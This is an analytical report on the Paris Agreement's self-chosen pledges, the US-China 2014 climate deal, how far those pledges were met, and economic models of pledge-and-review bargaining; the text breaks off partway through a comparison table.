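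Each side claimed success. India's environment minister, Prakash Javadekar, said he "had what he wanted". Christiana Figueres, the UN's climate chief, said a country's responsibility would now depend on its history, its growing capacity and its national circumstances. Stern called the 1992 categories "indefensible" as the basis for a new agreement, but when reporters asked whether the issue was settled, he said "I don't think so". The formula let negotiators continue the talks without deciding which interpretation was right.

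In the Lima decision, governments also agreed that each pledge would go beyond what the country was already doing. They listed information that each country could choose to include, such as a base year, the gases covered and why it considered its pledge "fair and ambitious". The convention's secretariat would add up the pledges before Paris, but nobody was assigned to judge them individually.

### The pledges of 2015

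By 1 October 2015, 147 parties had submitted 119 pledges, which covered 86 per cent of global emissions. The European Union submitted one pledge for itself and its 28 members. Another 14 pledges followed. The Kyoto Protocol had set emissions limits for only about forty countries.

Governments used their freedom in very different ways. Some promised absolute cuts, others gave general goals such as a climate-friendly path of development, and some made their pledges conditional on foreign support. In the decision that accompanied the Paris Agreement, published by the UNFCCC, governments noted "with concern" that their combined pledges would leave emissions in 2025 and 2030 too high for the cheapest routes to limiting warming to 2 degrees.

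China's pledge repeated the goal of peaking emissions around 2030 and added an intensity target, a cut of 60 to 65 per cent in carbon dioxide per unit of GDP between 2005 and 2030. This partly answered the complaint that nobody knew how high the peak would be, but estimating it still required predicting China's economic growth. If the economy reached five times its 2005 size by 2030, for example, the target would allow emissions of 1.75 to 2 times the 2005 level.

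Obama and Xi met again in Washington that September. In the White House's *Joint Statement by President Obama and President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), they reaffirmed the November formula and added that the Paris agreement should reflect differentiation "in relevant elements" and "in an appropriate manner". This vague wording implied that negotiators could treat each subject separately instead of applying one division of countries to the whole treaty. The presidents also called for a stronger system of reporting and review, with flexibility for developing countries that needed it. That was a concession by China, whose allies among the Like-Minded Developing Countries still wanted separate reporting systems for rich and poor countries.

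Both presidents could also cite progress at home. The United States had completed its Clean Power Plan in August, raising the planned cut in power plant emissions by 2030 from 30 per cent in the 2014 draft to 32 per cent. China planned to start a national carbon market in 2017.

### What the Paris Agreement requires

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. It is a treaty, but not every provision creates a legal obligation, as Bodansky (2016), in *The Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*, explained. The verb usually shows which ones do. These are the main duties in UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*:

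| Article | Who | Duty | Key word | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2 | Every party | Prepare, submit and maintain a pledge | "shall" | Binding |
| 4.2 | Every party | Pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving it | "shall" | Binding duty of effort |
| 4.3 | Every party | Make each pledge go beyond the last | "will" | Disputed |
| 4.4 | Developed countries | Set absolute, economy-wide targets | "should" | Recommendation |
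| 4.4 | Developing countries | Do more, and move towards economy-wide targets | "should", "encouraged" | Recommendation |
| 9.1 | Developed countries | Provide finance to developing countries | "shall" | Binding, but with no amount |
| 9.2 | Other countries | Provide finance | "encouraged" | Voluntary |
| 13.7 | Every party | Report emissions and progress | "shall" | Binding, with flexibility |

Under Article 2.2, parties "will" implement the agreement to reflect equity and CBDR, "in the light of different national circumstances". Many developing countries had wanted a firmer text, under which parties "shall" implement the agreement on the basis of CBDR. Developed countries preferred a statement that the agreement reflects CBDR. Developing countries were wary of that wording because, if Paris already embodied CBDR, they could no longer argue that CBDR required something closer to Kyoto. The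 compromise left them free to make that argument.

In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, considered what the added phrase means. It concluded that the core of CBDR had not changed, but that a country's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances. This is close to what the Americans hoped for in 2014.

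Article 4.2, the central provision of the pledge system, requires each party to submit a pledge "that it intends to achieve" and to pursue domestic measures with that aim. The European Union and the small island states had wanted a legal duty to achieve the pledges, but the United States, China and India refused. Lawyers would call submitting a pledge an obligation of result and carrying it out an obligation of conduct. A country breaches the treaty if it submits no pledge, or if it submits one and then does nothing. A country that promises a 30 per cent cut and manages only 20 is not in breach, provided it made a serious effort.

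Scholars at first disagreed about whether the duty of effort was binding. *Obligations of conduct in the international law on climate change* recounts that Bodansky suggested the drafters had expressed an aim rather than a legal obligation, while Lavanya Rajamani, a professor of international law at Oxford, thought they had created binding obligations of conduct. The court adopted Rajamani's reading in 2025. Its advisory opinion does not bind governments, but national courts have begun to cite it.

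Under Article 4.3, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". The court read "will" as prescriptive here and held that governments have only limited discretion over what they pledge. Each must do its utmost, and the pledges together must be capable of meeting the temperature goal. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations* (2026), welcomed the result but doubted this part of the reasoning. She counted eleven paragraphs of Article 4 that use "shall", and argued that the drafters knew how to create a duty when they wanted to. Elsewhere in the article, "will" only makes a prediction, for example that emissions will take longer to peak in developing countries. Her doubts are more persuasive because she had been outside counsel in the case for Vanuatu, a Pacific island state that wanted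 strong obligations.

A dispute over one word in Article 4.4 nearly prevented the agreement. In the text that the French hosts presented as final, developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets, while developing countries "should" do more. This would have restored tiered obligations in the part of the treaty where the United States had fought them longest. The Obama administration also planned to join without a Senate vote, which it could hardly do if the treaty imposed a target that no American law contained. Some developing countries threatened to reopen other compromises if the word changed. After hurried talks, the secretariat announced that "shall" was a typographical error and replaced it with "should". Bodansky also treats it as a real mistake in a provision that negotiators had meant to be non-binding.

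### Review without judgement

The agreement has three review procedures. Under Article 13, every country reports its emissions and its progress towards its pledge, normally every two years. Technical experts check the reports, and other governments can then ask about progress. The rules are more flexible for developing countries that need it because of limited capacity. Under Article 14, the parties hold a "global stocktake" every five years, starting in 2023, to compare their collective progress with the agreement's goals. Each country must also submit a new pledge every five years, and must take account of the stocktake's outcome when it writes it.

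Article 15 creates a committee to promote compliance and requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". By April 2025, according to Rajamani, the committee had opened cases on 171 parties for failing to submit a pledge on time. It can ask why a pledge is missing but cannot consider the content of pledges.

The other two procedures have the same gap. The technical experts can report that a country is missing its target, but the rules forbid them to review the "adequacy or appropriateness" of its pledge. The stocktake can show that the world is missing its goal, but it covers only collective progress. No treaty body may therefore conclude that a particular country promised too little. The court's opinion made this more awkward by setting a demanding standard for pledges that none of the treaty's own procedures can apply. For now, national courts, campaigners and other governments are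 left to apply it.

Negotiators accepted weak review to get wide participation. Bodansky noted that the Paris Agreement has no enforcement mechanism, and he thought nobody could say definitively how much it mattered that the agreement was binding. Making it a treaty may at least have signalled a stronger commitment.

### Where the tiers survived

Self-differentiation replaced tiers for emission targets, but tiers survive elsewhere, most clearly in finance. Under the Paris Agreement, developed countries "shall" provide money to developing ones, continuing their existing obligations under the 1992 convention. Because of that link, the United States could accept "shall" and say it was taking on nothing new. Developing countries also wanted the treaty to specify an amount, but the governments moved it to the accompanying decision, where they agreed to set a new goal before 2025 of at least $100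 billion a year.

The drafters widened the group of possible donors cautiously. Some developed countries wanted any country "in a position" to contribute to do so, but many developing countries feared that others would decide who was in such a position and press them to pay. Article 9.2 therefore only encourages "other Parties" to contribute voluntarily. Elsewhere the drafters wrote that "support shall be provided", using the passive to avoid saying by whom. China had already offered money without accepting a duty to give it. In the September 2015 statement, it announced a fund of 20 billion yuan for other developing countries, about as much as the $3 billion that the United States had pledged to the Green Climate Fund.

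The agreement's other distinctions between countries are weaker. All countries follow the same reporting rules, but developing countries can ask for flexibility if they lack capacity. The least developed countries and small island states may submit general strategies for low-emission development. The agreement doesn't define "developed" or "developing", or list the countries in each group. Turkey and several former communist countries tried to ensure they would count as developing, but the conference left the question open.

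Tiers also remained acceptable to both governments in other negotiations. Their *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016), published by the White House, called for a worldwide phase-down of HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, with separate timetables for developed and developing countries and funding from developed countries for developing ones. That October, governments agreed to amend the protocol along these lines. Columbia Law School's *Taking Account of National Circumstances in Environmental Instruments* (2017) counts the amendment among three agreements, including Paris, that negotiators completed quickly using various methods to allow for national circumstances. The United States, which had refused a permanent exemption since 1997, could accept tiers for HFCs because every country, including China, would eventually have to cut its use.

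Campaigners had warned that self-differentiation would let governments off too easily. During the Paris talks, Climate Action Network's *A Different Differentiation* called it "not good enough" and asked for a system that would respond to each country's changing level of development and capability. The criticism has force, because countries can adjust their pledges to their circumstances but the procedure doesn't require those that caused more of the problem to do more. Wen's argument at Copenhagen about historical responsibility is still reflected in the principle and in the finance rules, but it doesn't determine the size of any country's target.

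### How much the 2014 deal caused

In September 2016, the two governments described their leadership, including the 2014 announcement, as "a major contributor" to the Paris Agreement. Whether they were right depends on the part of the agreement in question.

The basic design of the Paris Agreement predates the US–China announcement. A year earlier, the Warsaw conference had invited every country to write its own contribution, and the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions judged before Paris that the Warsaw and Lima decisions already appeared to favour self-differentiation. The announcement settled whether China would use the new procedure to offer a limit on its total emissions, which Warsaw had left open. China-US Focus argues that this gave governments more confidence in a system of national pledges. That is plausible, though hard to measure.

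The effect on other countries' pledges is even harder to establish. Most of the pledges came after the announcement, but they also came after the Warsaw invitation, which had set the timetable. In October 2014, nearly three weeks before Obama and Xi spoke, European leaders had agreed to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent by 2030, so the first large emitter to name a target did not need the announcement as an example. India is a useful test because it was the country most likely to feel pressure from China's move. After Lima, King reported rumours that India was working on its own peak year for emissions, but its pledge of October 2015 had an intensity target and no peak year.

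The best evidence concerns the wording on differentiation. The formula appears in the announcement, then in the Lima decision, and then four times in the Paris Agreement, in the preamble and Articles 2.2, 4.3 and 4.19. (The drafters changed "in light of" to "in the light of".) Stern and Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, had an interest in taking credit for it. But Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, also noted that the Lima wording was the same, and Common Dreams, which thought the deal a disaster, wrote that negotiators had copied the phrase and that it broke the deadlock. The wording probably did carry over from the announcement, since sources that disagree about whether this was good agree that it happened.

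The Lima talks might have reached agreement without this formula, since climate conferences often run over time and exhausted delegates usually find wording they can accept. But the formula had an advantage over anything written that night, because neither China nor the United States could easily reject a sentence that its own president had approved a month earlier. China's delegates were still arguing for the old division in Lima. This suggests that the announcement had not changed China's general stance, but it makes the agreed text look more important.

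Wording from the September 2015 statement also appears in the Paris Agreement. The presidents wanted an "enhanced transparency system to build mutual trust and confidence", and Article 13 establishes an "enhanced transparency framework" for the same purpose. Both texts also allow flexibility for developing countries "that need it". The direction of influence is less certain here, because UN drafts had been circulating since February 2015 and the two governments may have borrowed from them. The match at least shows that Washington and Beijing had agreed on this point before the Paris conference.

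Other parts of the agreement came from elsewhere. The presidents' statement mentions only a goal of staying below 2 degrees, while the goal of pursuing 1.5 degrees was a central demand of small island states and the least developed countries. An informal group called the Friends of Rules did much to shape the rules on five-year pledges, information and accounting. It formed after Lima because its members thought that political disputes were crowding out such matters, and it included South Africa, Switzerland, New Zealand, the European Union and the United States. The French hosts had two weeks to turn a 54-page note full of competing proposals into a text that nobody would block. A US–China understanding could not have replaced any of this work, which might well have been useless if the two countries had quarrelled.

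The two countries' influence is easiest to calculate after Paris. The agreement would take effect 30 days after at least 55 parties, accounting for at least 55 per cent of global emissions, had formally joined. The United States and China accounted for about 38 per cent on the UN's count. If both had stayed out, countries with almost nine-tenths of the remaining emissions would have had to join. In March 2016, Obama and Xi announced that their countries would sign on the first possible day, 22 April, and on 3 September the two leaders submitted the documents formally joining the agreement at a joint event in Hangzhou, China. Obama joined on his own authority, without asking the Senate. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016, less than a year after the Paris conference, whereas the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to take effect.

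## Whether the pledges were kept

Four days after the Paris Agreement took effect in November 2016, Americans elected Donald Trump, who had promised to leave it. By 2025, the deadline for the US target, the United States had left the agreement, rejoined it and begun to leave again. China stayed in, and its targets run to 2030.

| Target from November 2014 | Latest figure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
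| US net greenhouse gas emissions 26–28% below 2005 in 2025 | 18% below 2005 in 2025 | Missed |
| China's carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 | Flat or falling from spring 2024 to the end of 2025 | On course, but too early to confirm |
| Around 20% of China's primary energy from non-fossil sources by 2030 | About 21.7% in 2025 | Met five years early |

### The American shortfall

The American figure comes from *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King, 2026), an analysis for the research firm Rhodium Group. Like the target, it is a net figure. The United States made about two-thirds of the cut that Obama had announced. It came closest during the lockdowns of 2020, when emissions were about 22 per cent below the 2005 level, calculated from Rhodium's annual growth rates, but that was still short of the target.

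There is no official figure for US emissions in 2025, and there may never be one. The EPA used to publish a national inventory every April, as the 1992 climate convention requires, but it abandoned the work in 2025, according to *EPA stopped tracking emissions. So this university stepped in* (Chemnick, 2026). Gaffney and King note that the agency released its last inventory, which covers 2023, only after a freedom of information request forced it to. CBS News reported that gross emissions in that inventory (before subtracting what land absorbs) were about 17 per cent below their 2005 level.

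The University of Maryland has since filled the gap. Desai, Camobreco and colleagues (2026), in *Greenhouse Gas Inventory and Analysis for the United States*, followed the EPA's methods and put net emissions in 2024 at 5,299 million tonnes. Adding Rhodium's estimated 2.4 per cent rise gives about 5,430 million tonnes for 2025. The target implied roughly 4,760 to 4,900 million, so the country missed it by 530 to 660 million tonnes, which is more than a third of what American power plants emit in a year. (This combines two datasets, so it is only approximate.)

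Under Kyoto, the Clinton administration had signed up to cut emissions to 7 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The United States had still not made that cut in 2024, twelve years after the Kyoto period ended. According to the Maryland figures, net emissions that year were 3.8 per cent below the 1990 level and gross emissions 5.1 per cent below.

### China's early success and its limits

China reached its energy target early because its planners brought the date forward. Their five-year plan for 2021–2025 aimed for a non-fossil share of around 20 per cent by 2025, according to the State Council of China. The official share was 17.9 per cent in 2023. It rose by about 1.9 percentage points in each of the next two years, as GMT8 Press (2026) reported from National Energy Administration data, which puts the 2025 share at about 21.7 per cent. Chinese statisticians count wind and solar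 power as the amount of coal a power station would have burned to generate it. The International Energy Agency counts only the energy in the electricity, which would give a lower share, but the 2014 target used the Chinese method.

The evidence for a peak in China's carbon dioxide emissions is good but recent. Carbon Brief's *China's CO2 emissions have now been 'flat or falling' for 21 months* estimated that emissions from fossil fuels rose by 0.1 per cent in 2025, while emissions from cement fell by 7 per cent. Solar output grew by 43 per cent and wind by 14 per cent, and coal generation fell by 1.9 per cent. Government data reported by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) also show that generation from non-fossil sources grew by more than total electricity consumption in 2025, and that thermal power output fell for the first time in a decade.

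China's emissions plateaued less than two years ago and could still rise again. Emissions from the chemicals industry grew by 12 per cent in 2025, and the fall in cement emissions depends on how much China builds. If total emissions rose again until 2030, China would still meet a target of peaking "around 2030".

It is now possible to answer Michael Levi's question of how far China's emissions would rise above their 2014 level before peaking. The main international estimates put them between a fifth and a quarter higher by 2024. China's 2014 target allowed all of this increase, which in tonnes was at least four times the American cut over the same decade.

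China is doing less well on the carbon intensity target it added in 2015, a cut of 60 to 65 per cent between 2005 and 2030. The government reported a cut of 48.4 per cent by 2020. Carbon Brief's figures show a further fall of 12 per cent by 2025, short of the 18 per cent target in the five-year plan, which brings the total cut since 2005 to about 55 per cent. China would need to cut intensity by another 12 per cent from its 2025 level to reach 60 per cent by 2030, or by about 23 per cent to reach 65 per cent.

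### What would have happened anyway

Whether a country kept its pledge does not show whether the pledge made it try harder. For example, the Supreme Court suspended the Clean Power Plan, the main policy behind Obama's target, in February 2016, and it never took effect. Yet by 2019 power plants had cut their emissions by more than the 32 per cent that the plan required by 2030.

Cheap natural gas caused much of the fall in US emissions, with help from wind and solar power. Burning gas emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide as burning coal for the same electricity, and Gaffney and King put coal generation 64 per cent below its 2007 peak. This reversed in 2025, when gas prices rose by 58 per cent from a very low level, coal generation grew by 13 per cent, and emissions from power plants rose by 3.8 per cent. People also burned more fuel to heat buildings because the winter was cold. Gaffney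 and King concluded that the Trump administration's policies had little effect on emissions that year.

Policy matters more over a longer period. In 2024, Rhodium projected that US emissions would be 38 to 56 per cent below 2005 levels in 2035. Rhodium lowered that projection to 26 to 35 per cent a year later, after Congress had cut back clean energy tax credits and the administration had started to repeal climate rules. At the low end of the new range, the country would reach Obama's 2025 target ten years late. Ben King told AFP that some progress would continue regardless, because solar, wind and batteries are among the cheapest things to add to the grid (AFP, via TerraDaily).

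Joe Biden adopted the lost policies partly to meet American climate pledges, so they could count as an effect of pledging. But the politicians who made the pledges also wanted the policies for their own sake, and might have passed similar laws without the Paris Agreement.

In China, the economic motive was strong enough to explain most of what happened. In *Clean energy drove more than a third of China's GDP growth*, CREA, a research centre on energy and air pollution, estimated that the economy would have grown by 3.5 per cent in 2025 without clean energy industries, instead of the reported 5 per cent. Investment in these industries reached 7.2 trillion yuan, about $1 trillion. China's government had reason to build solar farms even without its pledge to Obama, because it also wanted to support these industries, reduce smog and limit oil imports.

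The pledge may still have helped. Xie Zhenhua expected the 2014 commitments to be written into the five-year plans, and the 20 per cent goal was, with an earlier date. This is consistent with his account of an international target strengthening reformers at home, but equally consistent with planners revising a cautious target because solar panels had become cheap.

This problem extends well beyond the two countries. Joeri Rogelj, a climate scientist, pointed out in a thread on the UN's latest assessment that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than what their current trends would achieve (Rogelj, 2026). Analysts at Climate Action Tracker, which monitors governments' climate policies, allow for this in their *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). When a country's target would permit more emissions than its existing policies are expected to produce,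 they use the policy projection instead.

Most available estimates of what pledges are worth don't measure the effect of making a pledge. Climate Action Tracker calculated that removing the American targets adds 0.06 to 0.07 degrees to projected warming in 2100, but this assumes the United States would otherwise meet them, which the record gives little reason to expect. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) also sees evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but a government can have either a policy or a pledge without the other. Based on the evidence from the United States and China, the 2014 targets probably helped diplomacy more than they directly reduced emissions.

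### Leaving, returning and leaving again

Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would withdraw from the Paris Agreement. Under Article 28, a country could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and then had to wait another year. The administration gave notice on the first possible day, 4 November 2019, and the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Biden signed the papers to rejoin on 20 January 2021, and the country became a party again 30 days later.

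That April, Biden pledged to cut emissions by 50 to 52 per cent below 2005 levels by 2030, and in December 2024 his administration added a target of 61 to 66 per cent by 2035. Trump ordered a new withdrawal on returning to office in January 2025. The three-year restriction had expired, so the withdrawal took only a year. When it totals national pledges, the IEA treats the withdrawal as abandoning both of Biden's targets (IEA, *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*).

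Trump went further on 7 January 2026 by ordering a withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention, along with dozens of other international bodies. Every other member of the United Nations belongs to the convention. Withdrawal takes effect one year after formal notice. Only members of the convention can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the convention before returning to Paris.

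Obama had joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, reasoning that a treaty with no binding emissions target fell within existing law and a convention the Senate had already approved. This made joining quick, but it also meant the next president could withdraw without anyone's permission.

Senate approval might not have prevented the exit. The Senate consented to the climate convention in October 1992, and Trump ordered a withdrawal from it without asking the Senate. Jimmy Carter had likewise ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, as had George W. Bush when he left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia. Approval matters more for rejoining. Some lawyers argue that the Senate's 1992 consent is still valid, so a new president could rejoin the convention alone. Others think it would take a new two-thirds vote, and no court has settled the question.

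The Paris Agreement lacked bipartisan support in Washington, and a two-thirds Senate vote would mainly have been evidence of such support. Ordinary legislation is also vulnerable without it. Congress passed large clean energy tax credits in 2022 with only Democratic votes, and a Republican Congress cut them back three years later.

### How China and others responded

No other country followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement during Trump's first term. In January 2017, days before Trump took office, Xi had told the World Economic Forum in Davos that all signatories should stick to the agreement. Several American states formed an alliance to pursue the target themselves. After the second American withdrawal, the IEA's count of pledges to March 2026 still listed 194 parties, all those that had joined except the United States.

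China strengthened its pledge while the United States was leaving the Paris Agreement. In September 2020, Xi said that China's emissions would peak "before 2030", instead of "around 2030", and that the country would reach carbon neutrality before 2060. This counts against the view that China would act only if the United States did too, although cheap solar power had also made the promise easier.

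Xi announced China's target for 2035 by video to a UN summit on 24 September 2025, a day after Trump had told the General Assembly that climate change was a "con job". China would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak, raise the non-fossil share of energy above 30 per cent and increase its wind and solar capacity to more than six times the 2020 level. It was China's first target for an absolute cut, and its first to cover all greenhouse gases and the whole economy. Biden's negotiators had helped bring about that wider scope through a joint statement of November 2023, in which both governments promised that their 2035 targets would be economy-wide and include all greenhouse gases. China kept that promise after the United States had abandoned its own target.

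China's targets for 2035 are modest. The European Union's climate commissioner, Wopke Hoekstra, called them disappointing. The non-fossil share was 21.7 per cent in 2025 and needs to rise by only about 0.8 percentage points a year to reach 30 per cent in 2035, less than half the pace of 2024 and 2025. The emissions target has the same gap as the one from 2014, because Xi did not say when emissions would peak or at what level. A higher peak would allow higher emissions in 2035.

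Most other governments kept submitting pledges too. By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted a new one, according to the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text for that month's climate conference. Participation has therefore continued despite the loss of the United States, which, with China, did most to design the system. How committed the remaining governments are is harder to judge. Climate Action Tracker lists Canada and New Zealand alongside the United States as countries that are rolling back climate policy, though their governments might well have done so even without the American example.

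### The collective record

Every autumn, UNEP compares national pledges with the goals of the Paris Agreement. In October 2026, it projected warming of 2.6 degrees by 2100 if governments carried out their latest pledges in full, and 2.8 degrees under current policies, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). A year earlier, UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) projected 2.3 to 2.5 degrees under the pledges and warned that the American withdrawal would add about 0.1 degrees. The projection under current policies was 2.8 degrees in both years.

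The gap in projected warming between pledges and policies is now only 0.2 degrees. Rogelj's observation suggests that the gap is small because many governments promise little more than they already expect to do, though it could also mean that governments have caught up with their promises.

The convention's secretariat reached a similar result by adding up the pledges of 154 countries, which cover 71 per cent of world emissions. If countries kept these pledges in full, emissions would fall by 6 per cent by 2035, or by 9 per cent if developing countries also met their conditional targets, according to *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (Hürriyet Daily News). Limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would require a cut of about 60 per cent from 2019 levels.

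According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), UNEP has concluded that it is too late to meet the 1.5-degree limit without first overshooting it by more than 0.1 degrees. In the executive summary reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), UNEP calculated that emissions must fall 24 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035 to keep warming below 2 degrees. The new pledges would cut them by only 11 to 15 per cent.

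Each new pledge should go beyond the last, but the latest round did not produce faster cuts overall. The IEA estimated how each round would change carbon dioxide emissions from energy:

| Pledges | Implied change per year |
| --- | --- |
| First round, submitted in 2016 | +0.6% |
| Revised round, around the 2021 Glasgow conference | −1% |
| New round, to 2035 | +0.4%, or −0.3% if countries also meet conditional targets |

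Emissions have grown by about 1.1 per cent a year since 2010. The latest totals leave out the American targets, so some of the reversal since Glasgow comes from the American withdrawal. But *The new NDCs for 2035*, the Dutch government agency PBL's study of 104 new pledges, also found a growing gap between the pledges and pathways that meet the Paris goal.

The record looks better against expectations before Paris. The draft conference text puts expected warming at about 2.6 °C today, down from "more than 4 °C according to some projections". In November 2025, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, told governments that their pledges would bring emissions about 12 per cent below 2019 levels by 2035, whereas projections from before Paris had shown a rise of 20 to 48 per cent.

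Much of that improvement may have nothing to do with the pledges. Stiell's baseline came from three scenarios with little or no climate policy, one of which assumed so much coal use that many researchers now consider it implausible. UNEP notes that solar and wind power have grown faster since Paris than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. If forecasters had known how cheap solar panels would become, they would have predicted less warming even without an agreement. Growth in world emissions did slow, from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent since 2016. The timing is consistent with an effect of the Paris Agreement, but also with the effects of cheap solar power and slower growth in Chinese heavy industry.

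Over the past decade, emissions fell in 63 countries by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes and rose in 124 others by 7.2 billion tonnes, according to UNEP.

Governments met again in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026 and failed to agree on a common political statement. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the proposed "Antalya pact", which had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Third World Network's reporters blamed European brinkmanship and wrote that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reported that delegates agreed on 36 other agenda items. They did not agree on guidance about what national pledges should contain, so that item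 moves automatically to the next conference. Outside the negotiations, where no country could block the others, around 80 governments signed up to a global target to get 35 per cent of final energy from electricity by 2035.

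## Models and experiments on self-chosen pledges

Emissions records cannot show what a government would have done without its pledge, so economists and political scientists study pledges with mathematical models, laboratory games and survey experiments, where they can change one rule and hold everything else constant. Most of this work starts from free-riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' efforts while doing little itself.

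### A worked example of free-riding

Suppose countries A and B can each work to reduce a danger that threatens both. Every unit of effort, whichever country makes it, adds 6 to A's payoff and 4 to B's. The work gets harder as a country does more of it, so an effort of e by A subtracts e² from A's payoff, and the same effort by B subtracts 2e² from B's.

A country that considers only its own interests adds effort until the cost of a little more equals the benefit to itself. For A, extra effort costs 2e per unit, which equals its benefit of 6 per unit when e is 3. For B, it costs 4e per unit, which equals its benefit of 4 per unit when e is 1. Their combined effort is 4 units. A gains 24 from this at a cost of 9, for a net benefit of 15, while B gains 16 at a cost of 2, for a net benefit of 14.

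Both could do better by agreeing to do more. Each unit of effort is worth 10 to the two countries combined, so their joint payoff is highest when each raises its effort until another unit would cost it 10. A then makes an effort of 5 and B of 2.5, and their payoffs rise to 20 and 17.5. But each can gain by cheating. If A does its 5 units and B drops back to 1, B's payoff rises to 22 and A's falls to 11, which is worse for A than having no agreement. If A drops back to 3 while B does its 2.5 units, A gets 24.

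B would refuse a rule requiring equal effort, even though it might seem fair. If both countries must make the same effort e, B's payoff is 8e − 2e², which is at most 8 (when e is 2), compared with 14 without a rule. Two units each would also leave the total at 4, so the rule would only shift work from A to B. However, A could pay B to agree to a higher equal effort. If both did 3 units, A's payoff would be 27 and B's would be 6, and a payment of 9 from A to B would leave them with 18 and 15. Climate finance can serve the same purpose when it pays a poorer country to do more than it would choose to do alone.

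When each country chooses its own effort, B does not refuse, because neither country has to do more than it wants. For the same reason, the result is only 4 units of effort instead of 7.5.

### Harstad's model of pledge and review

Governments that write their own pledges still look at one another's before they commit, and the economist Bård Harstad has modelled the effect. In *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), each country proposes its own contribution, then all must accept the full set. If any country rejects it, they start again after a delay that reduces their payoffs, as Lippert and Tremewan (2021) explain in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*.

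How much countries pledge depends on what they know about each other's patience. If A knows exactly how much delay B can tolerate, A can trim its pledge slightly and be confident that B will still accept. B can do the same, and the pledges shrink to what each country would have done anyway. If A is unsure how patient B is, A pledges more because B might reject a low pledge.

Economists usually model a Kyoto-style negotiation with the Nash bargaining solution, in which the parties choose the contributions that maximise the product of their gains from the deal, or gA × gB for countries A and B. In Harstad's game, A's pledge maximises gA × gB^w and B's maximises gB × gA^w, where w is less than 1. Each country therefore gives the other's gains some weight, but less than its own. If w is one half, the countries in the worked example would make efforts of about 4.04 and 1.72. The total, just under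 5.8 units, is more than the 4 they would make without bargaining but well short of 7.5.

Harstad then placed this bargaining game inside a longer one, in a 2020 paper with the same main title that became an article in The Economic Journal in 2023. In each period, a country benefits from everyone's emission cuts and pays for its own. Its payoff is

aΣq − (b/2)(q − R)² − (c/2)r²

where Σq is the sum of all countries' cuts, q is the country's own cut, R is its stock of renewable energy and r is what it adds to that stock. The constants a, b and c set the value of a cut, the cost of cutting and the cost of investing. Without a treaty, each country cuts R + a/b. The best outcome for everyone replaces a with na, where n is the number of countries. With a given stock of renewables, each of two identical countries acting alone makes half the extra effort it should, and each of ten makes a tenth.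 Free-riding is therefore less severe between two powers than in the climate talks as a whole.

If the same countries take part under either procedure, pledge and review produces smaller cuts, less investment and lower payoffs for everyone. But when countries can choose whether to join, more of them do so because less is demanded of them, and in Harstad's model the larger membership more than makes up for the weaker pledges. For example, fifteen countries that each cut 4 units achieve a total cut of 60, compared with 40 for four countries that each cut 10. Weaker pledges are also easier to keep up without legal penalties, since a country gains less by breaking them.

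Harstad found that countries prefer pledge and review if there are many potential members, or if few of them would join a stricter agreement. After the 1990s more countries mattered for emissions, and seven that had signed up to Kyoto declined to contribute to its second round. Both changes favoured the Paris Agreement's pledge-and-review design. With only two potential members, however, a larger membership cannot compensate for weak pledges, so letting countries choose their own pledges would be better only if one of the two would refuse anything stricter. The Byrd–Hagel vote and China's refusal of binding targets suggest that both countries would have refused a stricter climate agreement.

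Harstad designed the model to explain five known differences and similarities between Kyoto and Paris, so its fit with them is not an independent test. Eichner and Schopf (2021) used a similar approach in *Pledge and Review Bargaining in Environmental Agreements* and reached the opposite conclusion. Like Harstad, they found that pledge and review attracts a large coalition and a Kyoto-style treaty a small one. But across a large set of possible economies, the Kyoto design left some countries better off than the Paris design and none worse off. In both models, letting countries choose their own pledges increases participation and weakens each pledge, but the models differ in which effect is larger.

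### "I will if you will"

Other economists argue that governments should not have to choose between deep cuts and wide participation. Peter Cramton, David MacKay, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft proposed that governments negotiate a single carbon price, under the slogan "I will if you will". A government gets nothing in return for raising its own pledge, but if it agrees to a higher common price, everyone else's effort rises along with its own. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) argue in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* that a price also gives negotiators one number to agree on instead of a separate target for every country.

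A common price also binds both countries symmetrically, but it doesn't require the equal effort that B refused. Suppose A and B agree on a price p, and each makes every effort that costs less than p per unit. A then does p/2 units and B does p/4. At a price of 10, these are the efforts in the best joint plan. A would prefer a price of 9 and B a price of 12, but even at 9, both would do much better than by choosing alone.

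| Arrangement | Effort by A and B | Total effort | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each chooses alone | 3 and 1 | 4 | 15 | 14 |
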